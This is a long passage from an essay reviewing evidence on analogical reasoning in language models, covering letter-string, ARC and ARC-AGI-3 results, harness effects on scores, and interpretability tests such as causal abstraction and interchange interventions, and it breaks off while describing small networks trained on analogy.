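Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets test something other than analogy. To find the letter two places after f in an unfamiliar list, a solver has to keep track of positions, and language models are known to be bad at counting. So they let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to use the code for this purpose.

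In one of their problems, q a h v changes to q a h m and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the letters, found that v and m were two places apart, and applied the same step to f to get the right answer, k w b t. In another type of problem, which required extending a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 usually didn't use code to measure the step. It assumed a step of one and got nine out of ten wrong.

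Webb and colleagues compared these results with those of 99 people on one-step problems and 97 others on two-step problems. People did much better than GPT-4 alone, but not detectably better than GPT-4 with code, which solved 70 of 120 problems (58 per cent). GPT-4 with code did about equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it probably hadn't memorised the problems.

The two conditions differ in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues instructed GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, but let GPT-4 with code write out its reasoning first, which it usually did. They also had GPT-4 with code try again when it declined to answer. Writing out intermediate steps can improve a model's answers even without code, and they report no test with written reasoning alone. So the improvement can't be attributed to counting with much confidence.

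Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. A solver doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter of the shuffled alphabet to see that s comes after it, and GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter. This seems right for one-step problems. Two-step problems require a little counting, but that can't explain why GPT-4 did badly on one-step problems. It could read the order when asked about it directly, but often failed to use it within a larger problem.

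Whether that failure counts against analogical reasoning depends partly on how we define the term. Webb and colleagues point out that thinking consists of separable processes, and that psychologists who test young children or animals take care not to mistake a failure in one for a failure in another. In their earlier study, GPT-3 could match the parts of a story about a genie moving jewels to the parts of a problem about moving gumballs, but then proposed physically absurd solutions. A poor grasp of physics is a reasonable explanation, but researchers need to measure that grasp separately, because if they could attribute every failure to some other process, no result would count against analogical ability.

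### Children and secret codes

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) did measure it separately. They gave five simple letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet to 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and four language models. They then gave equivalent problems in the Greek alphabet and in a list of keyboard symbols, which they described to the children as secret codes.

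| Share of correct answers | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did worse than GPT-4o in the Latin alphabet and better with symbols. Hodel and West had warned against judging an ability by whether a score is above or below that of human adults, since by that standard children couldn't reason by analogy. Comparing each group's own scores across alphabets avoids this problem. All four models got worse with each change of alphabet. The children made many mistakes, but about as many in every alphabet, which suggests that what they had learned about the problems didn't depend on the familiar letters.

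Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letters came one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did poorly on this task with symbols, so it may have failed the symbol analogies because it couldn't follow the order. Claude 3.5 handled the order about equally well in all three alphabets, but its performance on the analogies still dropped. GPT-4o also handled the order of the Greek alphabet well, but its score on the Greek analogies fell by 22 points. The reply by Webb and colleagues may therefore be right about only some models.

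The children and the models took slightly different tests. The children saw Greek letters, while the models read the letters' names ("alpha", "beta"). The models also had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

### Reasoning models and coloured grids

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Several studies have tested such models on puzzles made of coloured grids rather than letter strings. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

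A solver can sometimes get the new grid right with the wrong rule. Suppose the objects inside a box turn green in every example, and they are also the smallest objects. The rule "make the small objects green" then works until a small object appears outside the box. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev et al., 2023) groups ARC-style puzzles by concept to detect this kind of mistake. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", all designed to be easy for people. A solver that understands a concept should solve most of its ten puzzles.

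*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a more direct check on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words, and human judges assessed the rules. Scoring both distinguishes a model that found the intended rule from one that got the right grid by a shortcut or stated the right rule but drew the grid incorrectly. Three models without reasoning training scored much lower on the grids than the reasoning models. However, the written rule is part of the answer rather than a record of the working, so a model could produce the grid in one way and then write down a plausible rule that it never used.

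Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, instead required each rule to work on more test grids. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, used it to produce 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each, and checked every puzzle by hand. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

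A simple calculation helps to interpret these two figures. If a model either had the right rule for a puzzle and got all ten grids right, or lacked it and got none, it would complete 63 per cent of the puzzles. If instead it had the same 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would complete only

$$0.63^{10} \approx 0.01$$

or one puzzle in a hundred. The true figure lies between the two. The models often had something that worked on some grids and not on others. That could be a shortcut, but it could also be the right rule with occasional slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

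The scores also varied by concept. Qwen3.5-27B got 83 per cent on puzzles about the centre of a grid, 36 per cent on "same and different", and 33 per cent on counting. The low counting score fits the reply by Webb and colleagues. The "same and different" score is a reason not to read too much into the digit matrices, where models did well on sameness. Comparing whole shapes in a grid written as rows of numbers is evidently harder than comparing single symbols.

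Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and left out the strongest commercial models, which now solve nearly all the tasks in the older versions of Chollet's test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the system under test

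The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the official tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the example grids with small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while the best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent.

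These scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a skilled first-time player needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 per cent. A model that finishes every level but uses a quarter more actions than the person scores 64 per cent, so a total like that doesn't necessarily mean the model failed a third of the games.

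Scores then rose quickly. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two official scores for that model from the same day in September, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

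The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, its score fell at lower settings, to 38.6 per cent at medium. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4 per cent at every setting from medium upwards. Apparently, more reasoning at each step could partly make up for losing the earlier reasoning.

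GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had already shown a similar effect. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives its official score as 7.8 per cent and OpenAI's own figure as 38.3 per cent. That is nearly a fivefold increase rather than the threefold one in OpenAI's title, so the two percentages may not come from the same games. Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair if they are available to all users and weren't developed for the test, but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about it.

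An explanation of how a model reasons has to account for the harness, even when the harness is fair. Astra presumably had the same weights in both tests, so the weights alone can't explain why one score was so much higher. The system that scored 99.9 per cent included the network, its stored reasoning, and the software that condensed and returned that reasoning. GPT-4 with code was similar, since a program outside the network looked up the letters. Removing the stored reasoning is like ablating a part outside the network, and the lower score shows that the system relied on it.

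The latest figure comes from a news article and needs more caution. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), published in December, reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with a provider adapter, and that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entries are open source, scored 72.56 per cent. If this is right, researchers may learn more from the lower-scoring system, because they can inspect it.

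The argument about training data has also resumed with Opus 5, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder describes tests by Guanghan Ning on his private set of puzzle games. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though his tests can't identify the training data. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern with the shuffled alphabet, on much easier problems.

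### Different procedures, same answers

Behavioural experiments have ruled out the two simplest explanations of how GPT-3 solves analogies: that it only recalls answers, and that it applies fully general rules. It solved digit matrices that nobody had published before and deleted repeated letters in an alphabet that Hodel and West had made up, so it can't have relied only on remembered answers. But neither GPT-3 nor the later models that had to answer immediately could apply a successor rule equally well to every order they were given.

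Wrong answers can narrow this down further. For example, if x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, which counts as an error although it follows a valid rule. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39 per cent of people's errors followed some valid alternative rule, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. So the models were less accurate than people and often made different kinds of errors, such as using the ordinary alphabet instead of the shuffled one.

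Webb and colleagues put the figure for GPT-4 with code at 46 per cent (23 errors) and called its errors more human-like. But 22 of the 23 came from two problem types, sorting and repairing a sequence, where alternative rules are easy to find. The similarity to human errors may be largely due to which problems GPT-4 happened to get wrong.

Even a close match between a model's performance and people's does not show why they match. GPT-3 and the students did worse on the same letter-string problems, possibly because they solved them in a similar way. Hodel and West offer another explanation, that people may publish fewer solutions to the kinds of problem they find hard, so a model that learns from published text would be weaker on those too. Webb, Holyoak and Lu themselves allowed that GPT-3 might solve complex problems "in a holistic and massively parallel manner", whereas people would break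 them into simpler ones.

Different procedures can give the same answer to every problem. To change p d i c, one solver might find c in the list and read off the letter after it. Another might turn every letter into its position, add one to the last position, and turn the result back into a letter, as GPT-4 did with code. Both get p d i s, and both will get the right answer in any other alphabet, so we can't use correct answers to work out which procedure a solver used. We might be able to use mistakes, because a solver that counts positions should make more errors towards the end of a long list, while one that reads off the next letter shouldn't. But this won't work for a network that makes no mistakes, and a network that does make them may use a procedure that nobody has thought of.

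Researchers have since traced some of the components that language models use to solve letter-string analogies. Such experiments can distinguish between procedures that always give the same answers. For example, if a network uses positions, replacing its internal representation of c's position with that of t's should make it answer n instead of s.

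## What an internal explanation has to show

If a researcher replaces c's position with t's and the model does answer n, that is good evidence that the model used positions on this problem. It doesn't show which components read the position, or whether the model would do the same with another alphabet. Researchers have several tests for whether such findings amount to an explanation, and an account can pass some and fail others.

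### Five tests

Many accounts start from a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly performs the task. A circuit for the letter-string problems might consist of two attention heads. Head A would find the target's last letter in the listed alphabet, and head B would copy the letter after it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network actually computes. Researchers often measure something weaker, which is whether the outputs match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different output from the whole network. By this measure, a circuit has to reproduce the network's mistakes too. If A and B solved every problem but the network gets a third of them wrong, the account fails. Matching outputs isn't enough, though,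 because the outputs would be the same whether the network counts positions or reads off the next letter. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps agree as well.

A complete account includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. Suppose a third head, C, takes over whenever B fails. A and B alone still reproduce every answer, so the circuit looks fine until somebody disables B. Then the circuit stops working while the network carries on. (Language models do sometimes compensate for a disabled part.) A careful test removes the same set of components $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole network $M$, for many choices of $K$, and checks that performance $F$ stays close:

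$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$$

Minimality means that the account contains nothing superfluous. The entire network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for anything it does, but citing the whole network explains little. To test for minimality, researchers can remove each component and see whether performance drops, but they have to repeat the test after removing some of the others. If heads B and C can back each other up, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both would wrongly appear superfluous without the second test.

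An explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that were not used to find it, a standard Sharkey and colleagues stress. A list of past problems and the network's answers to them cannot do this, but the account with heads A and B can. For example, if a prompt listed the alphabet backwards and labelled it as backwards, B would presumably still copy the letter that comes next in the list, so the account predicts a specific wrong answer.

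Finally, the account has to be short enough for a person to understand. A computer can use the full list of weights to predict everything the network does, but a reader can't understand the network from that list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, because a good explanation exploits regularities so that a person can recover many observations from a much shorter description. They add that compression isn't sufficient, since a zip file is smaller than the original but no easier to understand.

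### When everything may matter

In holistic reasoning, completeness and brevity can conflict. Suppose an answer may depend on any of twenty facts in a story. If each fact pushes the answer one way by a fixed amount, whatever the others are, a complete account needs only twenty numbers. If the effect of each fact also depends on each of the others, the account must also describe 190 pairs. If every combination of facts can have its own effect, there are $2^{20}$ combinations to describe, just over a million. The overloaded ship is a case of the first kind, which is why the clerk's explanation was short. Nobody yet knows which kind of case the mule and the pears are for a language model.

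A researcher can always shorten an account by leaving out the weaker interactions, but the shorter account will be wrong about some inputs. One account might have three rules and predict 90 per cent of a model's answers, while another has 4,000 rules and predicts 99 per cent. I don't think either is better in general, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

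More detail can make an explanation worse. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, "because it was crimson" is more exact than "because it was red", but misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. An explanation loses nothing by leaving out details that make no difference. Holistic reasoning may be harder to explain because fewer of its details can be left out this way.

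### Causal abstraction

The most developed test of faithfulness is causal abstraction, which checks whether a network's internal states correspond to the variables of a simple algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought it to neural networks from earlier work on causal models. The researcher writes an algorithm that might solve the task, then changes the network's internal states to find ones that behave like the algorithm's variables.

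Their standard example is relational. Given four items w, x, y and z, say whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. The items themselves don't matter, only whether they match, and the last step compares one relation with another, so this is about the simplest higher-order relation there is. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

$$p = [w = x], \qquad q = [y = z], \qquad \text{answer} = [p = q]$$

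For the base input (a, a, b, c), $p$ is true and $q$ is false, so the answer is no. For the source input (d, e, f, f), $p$ is false and $q$ is true, so the answer is also no. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations thought to hold $p$ with their values from the source input. If these activations do hold $p$, both comparisons are now false and the network should answer yes.

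| Patched from (d, e, f, f) into (a, a, b, c) | w equals x? | y equals z? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | False | No |
| First comparison | False | False | Yes |
| Second comparison | True | True | Yes |
| Both comparisons | False | True | No |

The network also outputs "no" when it runs normally on the source, so a "yes" after the patch can't be the source's answer carried over.

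One such patch is weak evidence that the activations hold the comparison, because the network would also switch to yes if they held only the letter w. It would then compare d with a and find them different. Patching from the source (d, d, f, f) separates the two hypotheses. The answer stays no if the activations hold the comparison, since "w equals x" is true in both inputs, but becomes yes if they hold only w. This test can't exclude a third possibility, that the activations hold both w and x and the network compares them later.

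*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a search for this kind of substructure. The representations of simple equality matched the algorithm perfectly and didn't break down into representations of the separate items. The representations of lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal") also matched perfectly, but they did break down into the identities of the words. So a perfect match may mean that a network represents a relation, or only that it still has the words needed to work it out.

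Researchers summarise many patches in one number, interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{patches after which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{all patches tried}}$$

In an invented example, a researcher tries 200 patches. The algorithm predicts that 80 of them will change the network's answer and 120 won't. The predictions are correct for 52 of the 80 and 116 of the 120, which makes 168 out of 200, or 84 per cent. Patching activations that have no effect would have scored 60 per cent, because all 120 predictions of no change would have been correct. Studies that report only the total can hide the fact that the predictions were correct for only 65 per cent of the patches that should have changed the answer.

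*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100 per cent as an exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate. This makes sense if researchers can try every patch. *Causal Abstraction* includes a small network, built by hand to follow the algorithm, that takes four shapes as input instead of letters. Each can be one of three shapes, so there are $3^4 = 81$ possible inputs. That gives 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source for one comparison, and 531,441 ways to patch both comparisons from two different sources. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. A language model has far too many inputs for such a check, so its score is always an estimate from a sample.

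A variable in a trained network is also seldom confined to a tidy group of neurons, so distributed alignment search patches activations in a different coordinate system. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it, a learned transformation turns the activations into new coordinates, some for each variable of the algorithm and the rest for activity that makes no difference. The researcher swaps one variable's coordinates and transforms the result back. In the original method, the transformation is a rotation, which is trained until the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. Training can therefore produce a rotation that gives those answers even if the network doesn't normally work that way.

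### Patching through an unused pathway

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can change a network's output through a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

Take two coordinates of a network's activations, $u$ and $v$. On normal inputs $u$ is 1 when the first comparison is true and −1 when it is false, but no later component uses it. The answer would respond to $v$, but $v$ is 0 on every normal input. The network gets the first comparison to its output by some other route entirely. Now suppose that the search settles on the diagonal direction between $u$ and $v$. The base has activations (1, 0) and the source has (−1, 0). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal with the source's gives

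$$(1, 0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The patch has moved $v$ from 0 to −1, and if the later layers respond strongly enough, the answer flips as the algorithm predicts. Yet neither coordinate affects the network's ordinary answers. No later component uses $u$, and $v$ is 0 in both inputs, so patching either one alone would do nothing. The effect comes from a combination, (0, −1), that never occurs on a real input, so one precaution is to check whether patched activations resemble any that the network produces without patching.

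Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, and Geiger is an author of both the warning and the reply. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued in part that the explanations found by distributed alignment search are useful because they still let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once both sides state the purpose of an explanation. This seems right if the purpose is to steer a model. But if the purpose is to explain how the network answers when nobody interferes with it, an explanation based on a dormant pathway is wrong, even if the pathway can be used to steer the model.

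### A map that can fit anything

Using only rotations means assuming that networks store information linearly, along directions in the activations, but there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, so it is natural to allow more flexible maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, with perfect accuracy. Passing the test is then almost no evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm. The proof needs five assumptions. Three are that the network solves the task, that the possible inputs are countable (as strings of text are), and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to accommodate the algorithm's steps. The proof relies mainly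 on the other two, which are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, every layer has some activations that lead to it.

Roughly, the map can then perform the reasoning itself. Since the activations still identify the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute from them whether w equals x. It can then select activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires, even if the network itself doesn't contain the comparison.

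Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, on a small three-layer network that had learned the equality task. With linear maps, the algorithm with two comparisons fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, as in earlier work. With non-linear maps it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent discovery about where the comparisons are depended on the choice of map. On a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex map still scored over 80 per cent. (One algorithm, which merely copies the first item before computing the answer, stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was too small. In any case the theorem says only that a perfect map exists, and training may not find it.)

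They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on naming the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The largest model learned the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the beginning. The linear map's score followed the model's ability more closely.

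The strongest reply to this comes from one of their own extra experiments, in which a map had low accuracy on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than how the model picks a recipient. Testing on new items can therefore expose at least some of these empty matches, and so can running the same search on an untrained network. If the untrained network also scores 100 per cent, the score is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

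Sutter and colleagues lean toward treating linear maps as safe, but they admit they can't justify this formally and recommend deciding case by case. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps too had learned a little of the task. A study of analogies should therefore either give some independent reason to think the model stores the relation linearly or accept that a flexible map may have supplied the relation.

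### Many explanations of one network

Even with simple maps, several explanations can pass. Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check nearly everything. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations both by finding circuits and then interpreting them, and by choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

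Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. They had an average of about 536 consistent readings each of their neurons as logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. A second search started from just two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted with an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. Both algorithms fitted somewhere, although they compute XOR by different steps.

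Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once helped, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

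Many of these circuits presumably differ by a neuron or two. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one, and they ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different explanation.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. A language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks, which might leave less room for alternative explanations, as it did with the logic gates, but it is also vastly wider, which might leave more. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over, but say that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why. I agree, mainly because nobody can list all the explanations of a large model, and a study that finds one good explanation has usually tested very few others.

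One response is to stop expecting a single correct explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. But if two rival algorithms for analogy both pass the tests, researchers still need an experiment for which the algorithms predict different results.

### Checking every step

Interchange accuracy compares final answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an explanation should also match the network at intermediate steps. It treats the network and the explanation as two programs with the same number of steps. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols (say, "the first comparison is true"), and another translates the symbols back into activations. The explanation must satisfy four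 axioms, each with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$.

| | Internal states | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | From the network's state before a step, the explanation gets the state after it | Replacing that one step with the explanation's version leaves the answer unchanged |
| All steps so far | Starting from the input, the explanation reaches the same state as the network | Replacing all the steps up to that point leaves the answer unchanged |

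The second row is needed because small errors accumulate. If an explanation has ten steps and each fails independently on 5 per cent of inputs, at least one step fails on $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent, of inputs. In the worst case, where no two steps fail on the same input, the figure is 50 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues note that the well-known study of the clock-arithmetic network gave evidence resembling the first row but none for the second.

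Researchers can easily check these axioms by running test inputs and counting the violations. Palumbo and colleagues applied them to a small transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a set of ten conditions like "Ann or Ben comes" and "Ben comes or Carla stays away", and the network has to determine whether all ten can be true together. These two are both true if Ben comes. The problem is holistic in a small way, because any one condition may rule out the only arrangement that satisfied the other nine.

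They concluded that the network first parses the text into conditions and then tries the possible arrangements, and they report that this account satisfies the axioms. The trained network's answer can depend on everything in the input, yet the explanation fits in a sentence. The problems have only five variables, which helps, because there are just $2^5 = 32$ arrangements to try. With fifty variables there would be more than a quadrillion. No network could try them all, and whatever it did instead might be much harder to describe.

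Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They also leave out the question of when a person can understand the explanation, which they consider too subjective to formalise.

### Could people understand the explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation of a network by four properties. It is model-level, meaning it concerns the network and not the software around it, so the harness that raised Astra's score would need a different kind of explanation. It is ontic, meaning it refers to things that exist in the network rather than to convenient fictions. It is also causal-mechanistic, following the process from input to output without gaps, and it is falsifiable. A successful probe alone doesn't meet this definition. Neither does the statement that a model answers politely because its developers wanted it to, because it gives a purpose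 but no mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers should try to match it. The results of Méloux and colleagues raise a problem for this view, because as long as thousands of explanations pass the tests, nobody can tell which is the ideal one. The results don't refute the view, since the tests may be at fault.

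The larger worry is that a network may rely on concepts that no person could grasp, even with help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything important about how an intelligence of a suitable kind behaves, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. They leave others to define which kinds are suitable, and they offer no argument that either form is true. They say this kind of research can't succeed if the weak form is false.

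Holistic reasoning could be hard to explain even if it involved no alien concepts. Every step in a network's handling of the mule and the pears might be familiar, but there might be too many of them. Under the strong principle, people can take as much time as they need and use notes and other aids, so an explanation that took someone twenty years to follow would satisfy the principle but still fail the test of being short enough to understand.

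### Questions to put to any study

- Did the researchers change the network's activations, or only read information out of them?
- Does their account match the network's intermediate states, or just its answers?
- Do the patched activations resemble any that occur on real inputs?
- What does the same method score on an untrained network?
- Did they predict the network's behaviour on new words or formats before testing it?
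- Which rival explanation did they test, and what result would have favoured it?
- How much of the behaviour does the account leave out, and how long would it become if it covered the rest?

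## Small networks trained to reason by analogy

These questions are hard to study in a full-size language model because nobody knows exactly which relations appeared in its training data, or how often. Researchers who train a small network on invented facts know every relation in the data. They can save the weights throughout training to see when an ability appears, then train the network again with one condition changed. However, what the network learns may have little to do with human analogy.

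Two studies presented at the same machine-learning conference in 2026 took this approach. Minegishi and colleagues, whose one-layer network came up earlier, trained networks and measured what changed inside them. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved theorems about an even simpler network and then ran experiments. Both studies conclude that analogy depends on the network representing corresponding things with similar internal vectors, but they define analogy differently.

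### Two sets of entities with the same relations

Minegishi and colleagues divide 20 entities, which are meaningless tokens, into two sets of ten, here called blue and red. They label every ordered pair of blue entities with a relation drawn at random from 10,000, and no blue entity has the same label on two of its outgoing links. They then copy the whole pattern to the red set. If relation 4821 leads from one blue entity to another, it also leads from the first one's red counterpart to the second one's.

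The network sees three kinds of fact. The examples here use familiar words in place of the meaningless tokens.

| Kind of fact | Tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | entity, relation, entity | sun, attracts, planet |
| Compositional | entity, relation, relation, entity | Alice, mother of, father of, Carol |
| Analogical | entity, f, counterpart | sun, f, nucleus |

The compositional example skips Bob, who is Alice's son and Carol's father. The token f stands for the mapping from blue to red. Minegishi and colleagues call it a functor, a term from category theory for a mapping that preserves structure.

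The test set is a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical ones, all withheld from training. For example, a network might train on "planet, f, electron" but never on "sun, f, nucleus". To complete "sun, f", it has to use the fact that the nucleus has the same relations to the other red entities as the sun has to the other blue ones.

The default settings use ten pairs and withhold a tenth of them, so each training run tests one analogy. In principle the network could get it right by elimination, since only one red entity has never been the answer to an f question. The other experiments make this unlikely. The network fails when there are too few relations or too many missing atomic facts, even though elimination would work just as well in those cases. It also succeeds with 50 pairs.

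### Memorising, composing, and then analogy

The default network (one layer, one head, width 128) first memorises the training facts, then solves the withheld compositional facts, and only later solves the withheld analogies. Withholding more examples of one kind has little effect on how well the network solves the other. The two abilities also respond differently to changes in training.

| Change | Composition | Analogy |
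|---|---|---|
| More entities | Keeps close to memorising | Takes much longer |
| Only 100 relations | Learned | Not learned |
| Many atomic facts removed | Learned | Not learned |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | Learned | Learned sooner |
| Weight decay of 1 | Learned | Not learned |
| Wider vectors (64, 128, 256, 512) | Improves steadily | Almost never at 64, best at 128 and 256, harder again at 512 |

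Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, which discourages memorising. The strongest decay prevented analogy, which suggests that analogy needs more than that discouragement. Deeper networks also did badly at first, but did well after Minegishi and colleagues tried other learning rates. So a failure in this table may reflect an unsuitable training setting rather than a limit of the network, and the failure at width 512 could have the same cause.

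Varying the number of relations gives the best evidence of what the network has learned. Each set has 90 links, which form 3,645 pairs of links that start from different entities. With 10,000 labels, the expected number of these pairs that share a label is about 0.4. Nearly every label in use therefore occurs once among the blue entities and once among the red, so a single shared label is enough to identify a counterpart. With 100 labels, about 36 pairs share one. A solver could still find the correct mapping by comparing whole patterns, because the combination of an entity's nine outgoing labels almost always identifies it, but the network fails. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that analogy needs diverse relations. However, ordinary analogies use relations such as "attracts" or "causes" that hold between a great many things, so the failure with 100 labels may be the more realistic case.

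With 1,000 relations, the network learned to solve the analogies and then gradually lost the ability with further training. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that it began to fit the training facts too closely. An explanation of how a network solves analogies may therefore be correct for only part of its training.

### Alignment and addition

They explain the successful networks by two processes. During training, the vectors of corresponding entities move into matching positions, so that the same step leads from each blue entity to its red counterpart. When the network then processes "sun, f", the attention head at f copies information about the sun, and the residual stream adds it to the vector for f. The sum is close to the vector for the right answer:

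$$e_t \approx e_s + f$$

Here $e_s$ is the source entity and $e_t$ its counterpart. (Researchers had long known similar arithmetic from word vectors, where king minus man plus woman lands near queen.)

Two measurements support this account. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between entities that correspond:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

The vector of entity $i$ is $h_i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each distance twice, once for each order of the pair. Low energy means counterparts are close together.

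Parallelism checks whether the step from source to target points the same way as f:

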